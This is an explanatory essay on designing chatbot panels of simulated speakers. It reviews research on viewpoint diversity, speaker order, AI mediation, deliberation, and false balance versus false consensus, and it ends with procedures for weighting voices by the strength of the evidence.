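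In the test closest to a simulated panel, models wrote essays from sketches of real contributors. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41 percent of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with about 18 percent when one model played the different writers. Simulated speakers who disagree should differ more than this, but a café owner and a franchise owner who both oppose a $20 wage would probably give many of the same reasons in different styles.

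Model-written speakers may also be milder and vaguer than the people they represent. On yes-or-no questions, 76 percent of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 66 percent of the model essays written for variety. Human writers tended to name a specific case or remedy, while models more often used the phrase "research indicates."

Editors invited the human contributors, presumably with variety in mind, so the gap between models and ordinary people may be smaller than the study found. These contributors are still a fair standard for a panel, because its designer selects viewpoints as an editor does. The study measured variety, not quality, and some eccentric arguments may not be worth keeping.

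Using another model to pick the best of many generated speeches could remove much of the variety that the prompt added. In *Argument Collapse*, all six automatic evaluators tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones.

### Finding the positions a model leaves out

A designer can start from real opinions instead of asking a model to imagine them. Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, did this for group discussions of climate policy in the Netherlands:

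1. Software sorts more than 12,000 responses to a national consultation into clusters, and a model writes a profile of each cluster's attitudes, motives and arguments.
2. During the discussion, the model compares what people have said with the profiles and picks a viewpoint that is missing.
3. It looks for points that someone with this viewpoint would dispute, and searches a collection of trusted documents for evidence.
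4. It shows the group a card describing the missing person, then raises the objection. It keeps a record so that it won't repeat itself.

Sixteen master's students, in groups of four, tried this system and another AI that summarised common ground and suggested compromises. Each discussion lasted 15 minutes, and the AI sent a message every three minutes. When the AI added missing viewpoints, fewer people moved further in the direction their group already leaned. The summaries of common ground risked pushing people further that way.

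Sixteen students are far too few to settle which AI is better, but the method of finding speakers is worth copying. For a question about the minimum wage, a designer could use comments from a city's public consultation. If no such collection exists, asking several models for positions should work better than asking one.

### Who speaks first

When models write in turn, the first can influence what all the others say. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model discuss 798 multiple-choice questions over four rounds, then take a majority vote. They repeated this with ten combinations of models. When the weaker and stronger models had started with different answers and the group adopted one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 80 percent of the time if that model spoke first and 59 percent if it spoke last. The group's overall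 accuracy was 68.8 percent with the stronger model first and 66.4 percent with it last.

Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable restored a little under half of the influence it lost by speaking last. A similar instruction might stop a panel's later speakers from drifting towards the opening speech.

Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment that seems to conflict with this finding, in which viewpoints placed later had more influence on the outcome. The models in that experiment wrote their viewpoints independently, and the researchers changed only the order of presentation. Both findings can be true, because a model that speaks early influences what the others write, while a finished text may carry more weight when it appears late.

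A designer can deal with both by having the model write each opening speech in a separate conversation, then shuffling the speeches for each user. Writing them separately probably matters more than shuffling, because the audiences in these experiments were models, and order mattered little to Khan and colleagues' human judges.

### Whether to add a summary

After the speeches, another model can summarise them or look for a statement that everyone could accept. The best-known test of this with real groups is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and the system drafts many possible group statements. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, it then picks a few through a simulated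 election, based on how each member would rank the drafts. The members criticise the result, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, and the topics included the minimum wage. *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground*, in Positive News, reports that members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. This is a modest lead, though the AI took only seconds and the mediators several minutes.

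Tessler and colleagues found that groups were less divided after AI mediation, but found no such effect when people simply shared their opinions. Panels that the user only reads may also fail to reduce division, because they too only present opinions side by side. However, a group can become less divided and still be wrong.

A statement of common ground also means less when the speakers are simulated. Members of a real group can reject a statement that leaves out their views, but a model that writes both the speeches and the summary can make the speakers agree on anything. A more useful summary would list the facts and values on which the speakers disagree.

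*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a panel in which two models and the user discuss a question, while a third model moderates and brings in the user at least once every three turns. A fourth model keeps a running list of agreements, open questions and the arguments so far. The moderating model had trouble enforcing all the turn-taking rules, so the designers put some of them into ordinary code. All 12 people who tried the system said it helped them consider multiple perspectives, but the study had no comparison group and did not test what they had learned.

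### What discussion adds to reading

If people in real groups learned mostly from the material and not from each other, a user would lose little by only reading a panel. Deliberative polls offer some evidence on this. As Fishkin and Luskin explain in *The Academic debate*, the organisers give a random sample of the public a balanced briefing on each proposal. Participants then discuss the proposals in small groups with trained moderators and attend sessions with competing experts and politicians.

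Deliberative polls can change opinions. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, reports on a three-day poll before the 2009 European elections. Compared with a control group, participants became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change, but it is hard to tell which part of the event caused this.

*When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) gives some support to reading as a way to deliberate. Goodin and Niemeyer followed a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. They argue that people do much of their deliberating internally. But the information phase came first, when the jurors had the most to learn, and the study had no control group.

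A later experiment better separated the effect of discussion from that of the briefing. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* summarises a deliberative poll on two local issues, airport expansion and the sharing of local revenue. Everyone received the briefing, but one group discussed the airport first and the other started with revenue sharing. Halfway through, both groups had read about revenue sharing but only one had discussed it. Discussion accounted for most of the change in views on that issue. It had a smaller effect on views about the airport, probably because people had already heard and talked about it a lot.

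*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) reports the most useful trial for a chatbot designer. In 2017, the researchers recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators and randomly assigned them to consider immigration reform in one of three ways. One group discussed it online with other residents of their state. Another worked alone through a questionnaire that required them to watch the same videos and consider the same trade-offs. The control group had access to the same material but could skip it.

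Working alone helped people more than just having access to the material, and gave them slightly more than half the benefit of discussion. But the measure averaged dozens of survey questions, including how satisfied people were and whether they thought they had changed their minds, so it doesn't show that discussion doubled what they understood.

### What a lone user misses

In a real group, someone can ask the user to defend a claim, and the user has to answer or back down. Minozzi and colleagues give this as one reason discussion might work better than private thought. A simulated speaker can make the same request, but the user can close the window without embarrassment.

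Simulated speakers also have no experience to report. A cashier in a discussion group can say that her hours fell after the last pay rise, and others can ask her about it. If a simulated cashier says this, the model has made it up. One participant in Shi and colleagues' study wanted to hear from "the people who are actually being directly affected", but the panel contained no such people. A designer should either quote real workers and owners or tell the model not to invent personal stories.

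Random samples, like those in deliberative polls, can bring in opinions the organisers never thought of. Meeting one another may also change what participants do afterwards. In 2019, more than 500 randomly selected voters spent a weekend discussing five national issues. A year later, they voted differently from a control group, and *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* attributes the difference to greater political engagement. Spending ten minutes with invented speakers is unlikely to have the same effect.

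*Deliberative Distortions* examines three problems with group discussion: members may converge on the same view, become more extreme, or let some people dominate. A lone user escapes the pressure to fit in, but this advantage may be smaller than it sounds. Minozzi and colleagues found little evidence that people who avoid conflict or have less education get less from discussion than from working alone.

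None of these experiments compares a simulated panel with a real group. If private questions improved understanding by 0.1 SD, a simulated panel by 0.15 SD, and real discussion by 0.2 SD, an experiment would need about 6,300 people per group to reliably distinguish the panel from either alternative.

### A procedure for building a panel

1. Collect positions from consultations, surveys or opinion pieces, then ask several models what is missing.
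2. Keep those that differ on a fact or a value that matters to the decision. Three to five will usually be enough.
3. Give each speaker a clear position, the best evidence for it and one real case.
4. Write the opening speeches separately and shuffle them. Label each speaker's position.
5. Ask the user which speaker they disagree with most and why, and have that speaker reply.
6. Summarise the remaining disagreements. Say which are about facts and what the evidence suggests, and which are about values.

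Step 5 is there because people in the senators' trial benefited from having to face the trade-offs even when they worked alone.

To check whether the speakers differ, a designer can remove their names, jobs and labels and ask readers to match each speech to a position. With four positions, guessing would be right about 25% of the time. If readers do little better, the speeches don't present distinct viewpoints.

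## Giving each side the room its evidence earns

A panel that gives four speakers 150 words each makes their positions look equally respectable. That does little harm when a city is choosing among four wage policies. But if the question is whether humans caused recent global warming, the same layout could lead users to believe that climate scientists are divided.

### Why equal voices might mislead

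The argument that multi-voice formats create false balance has three premises:

1. Giving two positions equal space suggests that they have equal support.
2. Readers use that suggestion when they judge how experts divide.
3. Telling readers how experts actually divide doesn't fully correct the impression.

If all three hold, a debate about the cause of global warming can mislead people even when every sentence in it is accurate, and adding a line about the scientific consensus won't completely correct the false impression. If only the third is false, a designer can keep the debate and add the line.

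Equal space can suggest equal support, depending on how readers think the designer picked the speakers. Suppose 18 of 20 experts support a claim. Two experts picked at random will disagree about 19 percent of the time, compared with about 53 percent if the experts are split ten to ten. So a reader who doesn't know the count and assumes the speakers were picked at random is right to treat their disagreement as evidence of an even split. If that reader first thought the two divisions equally likely, the chance of an even split should rise from 50 to 74 percent.

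But a designer who always picks one speaker from each side gets a disagreeing pair every time, however the experts divide. The pair then carries no information about the division. A reader who already knows the count has no reason to move at all, because both speakers belong to the 20. They may say something that bears on whether the claim is true, but the estimate of expert support should stay at 90 percent. Two simple mistakes would lower it:

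| What the reader does | Estimated support |
|---|---|
| Keeps to the count | 90% |
| Adds the two speakers to the count as if they were new (19 of 22) | 86% |
| Averages the count with the even split on the page | 70% |

### Economists and film critics

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether readers who are told how many experts hold each position still judge consensus by that count. One experiment analyzed responses from 393 Americans and used real answers from the University of Chicago's panel of prominent economists. Each participant saw one of four statements, with the percentage of economists who took each position on it.

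| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median US wages stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

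About half the participants saw only the percentages. The rest also read two comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, each labeled as such. On the carbon tax, the supporter wrote "This is as clear as economics gets", while the opponent objected that no sufficiently large tax was feasible worldwide.

Everyone then answered three questions about the economists: how much they agreed, how likely two picked at random were to share an opinion, and how many of another 20 would agree with the statement. The correct answer to the second question can be calculated from the percentages. It is about 87 percent for the carbon tax and 35 percent for the minimum wage.

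People who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues with strong agreement and issues without it. Judging from the test statistic, the comments narrowed the gap between the two by roughly 0.7 SD. Nearly all of the change was on the carbon tax and taxi fares, where readers saw less agreement. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on these issues to guide government policy.

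The effect was weakest, and not significant by itself (p = .107), on the question about 20 more economists, where the answer comes closest to repeating the percentage on the screen. Some readers may have known the percentage and still felt that economists were divided. A designer who only checks whether users remember the percentage could miss this.

Koehler also ran three experiments on film critics' reviews, with about 740 people in total. Participants saw how many reviews of an unnamed film were positive, mixed or negative, and estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. Those who read the excerpts distinguished good films from mediocre ones less sharply, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations.

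The effects were small in points. In the first experiment, people with only the table put good films 35.4 points above mediocre ones, and people who also read the excerpts put them 34.3 points above. In the third experiment, Koehler had people score each excerpt before judging the film, and the gap shrank more, from about 35 points to about 31. Paying closer attention to the excerpts seems to have increased their influence. Users spend almost all their time on the speakers in a debate or a panel, so the effect could be larger there than in a news article that quotes two experts.

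Nobody in the economist experiment read two comments that agreed, so some of the effect may come from reading any comments at all. In the film experiments, people who read two typical excerpts did better than those who read opposing ones and worse than those who read none, but none of these differences was significant. Koehler also chose subjects on which few people have strong opinions. Someone who already feels strongly about climate change might find the dissenting expert either easier or harder to dismiss.

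### Whether readers count the speakers

Readers sometimes treat the opinions they see as a sample of what other people think. In *Science by social media*, people read blog posts about climate change with comments underneath. When the comments agreed with the post, readers supported it more and thought that more of its other readers supported it. This happened whether the post accepted or rejected mainstream climate science.

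If people judge support by counting speakers, adding speakers to the stronger side should help. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this on 887 people, nearly all German university students. Participants watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease, in which either three advocates of vaccination faced three opponents or five advocates faced one.

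The discussion reduced support for vaccination in all three experiments, and the researchers found no reliable benefit from having advocates outnumber opponents. In the last experiment every guest spoke, but the researchers divided the same arguments among them, so five advocates made no more points than three. More than 80 percent of participants in that experiment remembered exactly how many advocates there were, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

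This is evidence against the simplest version of the second premise, in which readers count the speakers on each side. It also bears on one of Koehler's explanations, that seeing two opposed comments makes people think of two sides and pulls their estimates towards the middle. Koehler suggested testing this by showing comments in proportion to expert opinion, and five speakers against one comes close to that. However, Schmid and colleagues measured attitudes to the vaccine, not beliefs about how experts divide. Five speakers might still have corrected those beliefs without changing attitudes.

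A chatbot should avoid relying on extra speakers. A panel with nine climate scientists and one sceptic would be tedious to read and may protect people no better than a panel with one of each.

### What reduces the damage

Answering the dissenter helped more than outnumbering them. In Schmid and colleagues' second and third experiments, an advocate's rebuttal reduced the damage by roughly 0.5 to 0.85 standard deviations of people's changes, but didn't remove all of it. This matches the evidence that two-sided essays work better when they answer the opposing argument.

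Warning people about false balance also helped, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 SD in the second experiment and 0.1 to 0.3 SD in the third. Before the discussion, some participants read a short explanation of how false balance in the media works, which didn't say whether the coming discussion was an example. The warning protected people's intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine in both experiments, but their general attitude only in the second. It worked about equally well with and without a rebuttal, so a designer can use both.

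Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, compared a warning with a statement of the scientific consensus on climate change. The analysis covers 714 Americans, most of whom read a mock news article that gave climate scientists and contrarian scientists equal treatment. The warning explained how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. The consensus statement described studies that found 97 percent agreement on human-caused warming.

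| What people read | Estimated agreement among climate scientists |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| The balanced article | 63.5% |
| A warning, then the article | 70.0% |
| The consensus statement, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both, then the article | 83.9% |

The balanced article lowered the estimate by about 5 points, and the warning returned it to roughly its earlier level. The consensus statement raised the estimate far more, and adding the warning to it didn't raise it further. People's own beliefs moved less. Average acceptance of human-caused warming was 3.25 out of 5 after the article alone and 3.52 after the consensus statement and the article, and the statement's overall effect on acceptance just missed statistical significance.

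A consensus statement can also come after the arguments. Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, report three experiments in which people read contrarian claims about climate change, alone or alongside a climate scientist's views. The claims lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement even when the scientist's views were included, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference. Estimates did not fall among people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement, and some of their beliefs and estimates moved closer to the evidence. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) describes the statement as emphasising the broader consensus of experts.

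Debates presented with a statement of the scientific consensus don't always weaken readers' belief in it. In a 2018 experiment, 208 American students read an extract from a real public debate about climate change, evolution or genetically modified food, with an added sentence on the scientific consensus. Those who read about genetically modified food became more certain that scientists consider it safe, from 4.45 to 5.03 on a seven-point scale, and slightly more convinced themselves that it is. Those who read about evolution became more certain about what scientists think, but no more convinced themselves. The 83 who read about climate change showed no significant change on any measure. Every student read a consensus sentence, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the debate's.

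Warnings carry a risk that these experiments didn't measure. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) found that warning people about dubious experts on climate change and genetically modified food made them less likely to click on unreliable headlines. That is useful when the experts really are dubious. But a warning about false balance before a panel on the minimum wage could lead users to dismiss whichever economists they already disagreed with, so designers should save such warnings for settled questions.

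### Why the count failed and the statement worked

In Koehler's study, two comments distorted readers' judgement even though the readers had been shown exactly how expert opinion was divided. In Imundo and Rapp's study, the distortion disappeared when readers were given a general sentence about consensus. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers compared different things.

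Koehler compared people who had the count and the comments with people who had only the count. Nobody read the comments without the count, so the experiments can't show how much the count helped. Imundo and Rapp asked whether the statement undid the damage from contrarian claims. Suppose people estimate expert agreement as follows (the numbers are invented):

| What people read | Estimate |
|---|---|
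| Nothing | 65% |
| Two opposing voices | 60% |
| Two opposing voices and a consensus statement | 85% |
| The consensus statement alone | 90% |

Imundo and Rapp's comparison would correctly show that the statement more than made up for the damage, and Koehler's would correctly show that the voices still caused a 5-point loss.

Cook and colleagues' results fit this pattern. People who read the consensus statement gave an estimate 22.6 points higher, but still 11 points below the 97 percent they had just read. Some of that shortfall may come from the balanced article and some from distrust of the figure. The experiment didn't include a group that read only the statement, which would have shown how much each contributed.

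Differences in the materials may also have contributed. Koehler gave readers a table of numbers to interpret, which is less direct than a sentence stating that nearly all experts are on one side. Koehler cites an experiment on vaccines in which numbers did more to offset false balance when they came with a photograph of scientists. Estimates of expert agreement also have more room to rise on climate change. Cook and colleagues report that the public typically puts agreement among climate scientists at 57 to 67 percent, so a true statement of the consensus can raise people's estimates substantially even if an opposing voice cancels some of the gain.

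Timing is a less likely explanation. Koehler showed the economists' percentages to one group before the comments and to another group after them, and found no difference in how much agreement the two groups perceived. Cook and colleagues' statement worked even though it came first.

The third premise is therefore partly true. A clear statement prevents most of the harm on a settled question, but people would probably judge the consensus even more accurately if the designer left out the opposing voice.

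### Deciding whether a question is open

To use any of this, a designer needs to know which questions are settled. Michael Hand's epistemic criterion treats a question as open only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. Its two main rivals are the behavioural criterion, which treats a question as open if many people disagree about it, and the political criterion, which treats a moral question as open if the shared values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights, don't settle it.

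The behavioural criterion is the easiest to apply, because it requires only a survey. But it would make the cause of global warming an open question, since 27 percent of American adults think the warming is mostly natural. It would also reward anyone who can pay to spread doubt, as tobacco companies did.

The political criterion suits a company that doesn't want to tell users how to vote. It gives a chatbot a reason to defend everyone's right to vote while staying neutral on a $17 minimum wage. But it doesn't help with questions of fact, and its results vary from country to country.

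The epistemic criterion fits the aim of calibration best because it ties the treatment of a question to the reasons for each answer. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a chatbot's designer would be deciding for millions of people. Most designers will rely on expert opinion, which is sensible when experts have reached the same conclusion from several kinds of evidence, as they have on global warming. But agreement among experts is only a sign of good evidence.

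Expert agreement is sometimes a poor sign of how strong the evidence is. In a survey of American economists published in 1979, about nine in ten agreed, some with reservations, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. A chatbot that relied on that figure alone would have presented the question as settled. Researchers then began comparing neighbouring states with different minimum wages, and some found little or no loss of jobs. When Koehler later took the percentages from the Chicago panel, 38 percent agreed with a similar statement and 36 percent disagreed.

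Divided experts pose a different problem because their answers depend on the question. When the Chicago panel considered a $15 federal minimum in 2021, 45 percent expected it to lower employment in many states and 14 percent did not. The earlier statement was about whether workers would find it "noticeably harder" to get jobs. A model that quotes one poll as "what economists think" could make them look evenly split or about three to one in expecting job losses, depending on the poll. It should give the date, the exact question and the percentages.

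### Closing a question too early

A designer who worries only about false balance may make the opposite mistake and present an open question as settled. This mistake is easier to make in an essay, because no second speaker objects.

The Brier score, where lower is better, measures both errors on the same scale. Suppose experts strongly agree on 100 questions and are right about 95 of them. A reader who is 95 percent confident in each of the experts' answers will score about 0.05 on average. If false balance in debates lowers that confidence to 70 percent, the score worsens by about 0.06, to 0.11.

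Now suppose the better-supported answer is right on 60 of 100 open questions. A reader who is 60 percent confident in those answers scores 0.24. If essays present the answers as settled and the reader becomes 95 percent confident, the score worsens to 0.36. That increase of 0.12 is twice the increase the false balance caused.

With other numbers, false balance is the worse mistake. If a debate left people at 50 percent on the settled questions, the loss would be 0.20. But when the evidence is unclear, the comparison is a reason not to treat a claim of consensus as the safe choice.

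Overstating agreement can also hide the part of an issue that is still open. A user who asks how quickly a country should close its coal plants and is told that "the science is settled" may reasonably feel that the chatbot has changed the subject.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default and not steer users with an agenda, but still be willing to explore any perspective. "Objective" could mean treating the sides equally or treating them according to their evidence, and these lead to different answers on a settled question.

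The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, includes an example of an answer based on the evidence. A user asks for a brief case against "conversion therapy", which tries to stop people from being gay or trans. The approved answer reports that major medical bodies have found that the practice lacks scientific validity and is linked to depression and anxiety. It doesn't defend the practice, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. However, the user asked for one side, so the example doesn't settle what a model should do when someone asks whether the therapy works.

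In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to give users "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses" on political topics. A response can be all three on most political questions, but one that gives both sides equal space on the cause of global warming misrepresents the science.

Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude included using neutral terms, avoiding unsolicited political opinions, and being able to pass the Ideological Turing Test when describing opposing views. Anthropic also published an even-handedness test, on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Newer models have since replaced these.

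The test uses pairs of opposing requests. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one request is for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other is for an argument that the law weakens it. The score depends on whether the model answers both with equal care and detail. Separate measures cover whether the model acknowledges counterarguments and how often it refuses.

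This is a good way to catch a model that writes three paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, but it can't detect false balance. A model that wrote equally strong cases for human-caused and natural warming would score very well on such a pair, and would deserve to if users had asked for those arguments. But presenting the two cases as equally strong would be a fault in a reply to "What is causing global warming?". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledges people don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it.

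A test based on Koehler's method would detect both false balance and false consensus. A researcher would ask a chatbot neutral questions, some on which experts agree and some on which they don't, and show its answers to readers. Each reader would then estimate how many of 100 experts support the claim.

| | Carbon tax statement | Minimum wage statement |
|---|---|---|
| Economists who agreed | 93 | 38 |
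| Readers' estimates after a falsely balanced answer | 70 | 45 |
| Readers' estimates after an overconfident answer | 93 | 80 |

The readers' estimates here are invented. The falsely balanced answers convey a gap of 25 points between the two issues instead of 55. The overconfident answers are accurate on the carbon tax but make a divided profession look united on the minimum wage. If estimates vary about as much as they did in Cook and colleagues' experiment, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two formats would take about 300 readers per format.

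### A procedure for weighting voices

1. Break the question into separate claims, and separate the facts from the values.
2. For each factual claim, find out how experts divide. Record who they are, what exactly they answered, and when.
3. Read the dissenters' best evidence. If other experts have answered it, treat the claim as settled. If they haven't, keep the claim open even if most experts agree on it, and say which way they lean.
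4. Use a single voice for settled claims. Raise the main doubt as an objection and answer it immediately. Give separate speakers only to positions on open claims and on values.
5. If the user asks for a debate on a settled claim, say how experts divide before the first speech and again after the last. Explain that the format, not the state of the evidence, gives the dissenter half the time.
6. Give the better-supported side more evidence instead of more speakers.
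7. Ask test readers how many of 100 experts support each claim, and revise the answer if their estimates are far off.

The advice to repeat the statement in step 5 is a precaution in case users skip one of the statements. Statements have worked both before and after the opposing voices.

An answer of about 600 words on each topic might use the space like this:

| | Did humans cause recent global warming? | Should the federal minimum wage be $15? |
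|---|---|---|
| How experts divide | 90 to 100 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing it | In 2021, 45 percent of the Chicago panel expected lower employment in many states, 14 percent didn't, and the rest did neither |
| State of the dissent | Experts have answered it. A brighter sun would have warmed the stratosphere, which has cooled | Each side has studies that the other hasn't fully explained |
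| Format | One voice | Two economists, then a worker's and a customer's interests |
| Room | 50 words on agreement, 400 on evidence, 150 on the sun and why it isn't the cause | 50 words on how economists divide, 150 for each economist, 250 on who gains and who pays |

The weight-of-evidence statement for the first answer could be very short:

> Nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. You may have heard that the sun is responsible, so I'll explain how they ruled that out.

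The one for the minimum wage has to convey both the lean and the doubt:

> In 2021, the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether a $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states. About 45 percent said yes, 14 percent said no, and the rest took neither side. The two economists below disagree about the size of the effect, and neither view is fringe.

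If the user then asks whether to tax carbon, the chatbot repeats the procedure. In Koehler's data, 93 percent of the Chicago economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, so the chatbot can report that in a single voice. It can bring back the panel for the question of how much drivers should pay now to protect people who will be alive in 2100, because that is a question of values.
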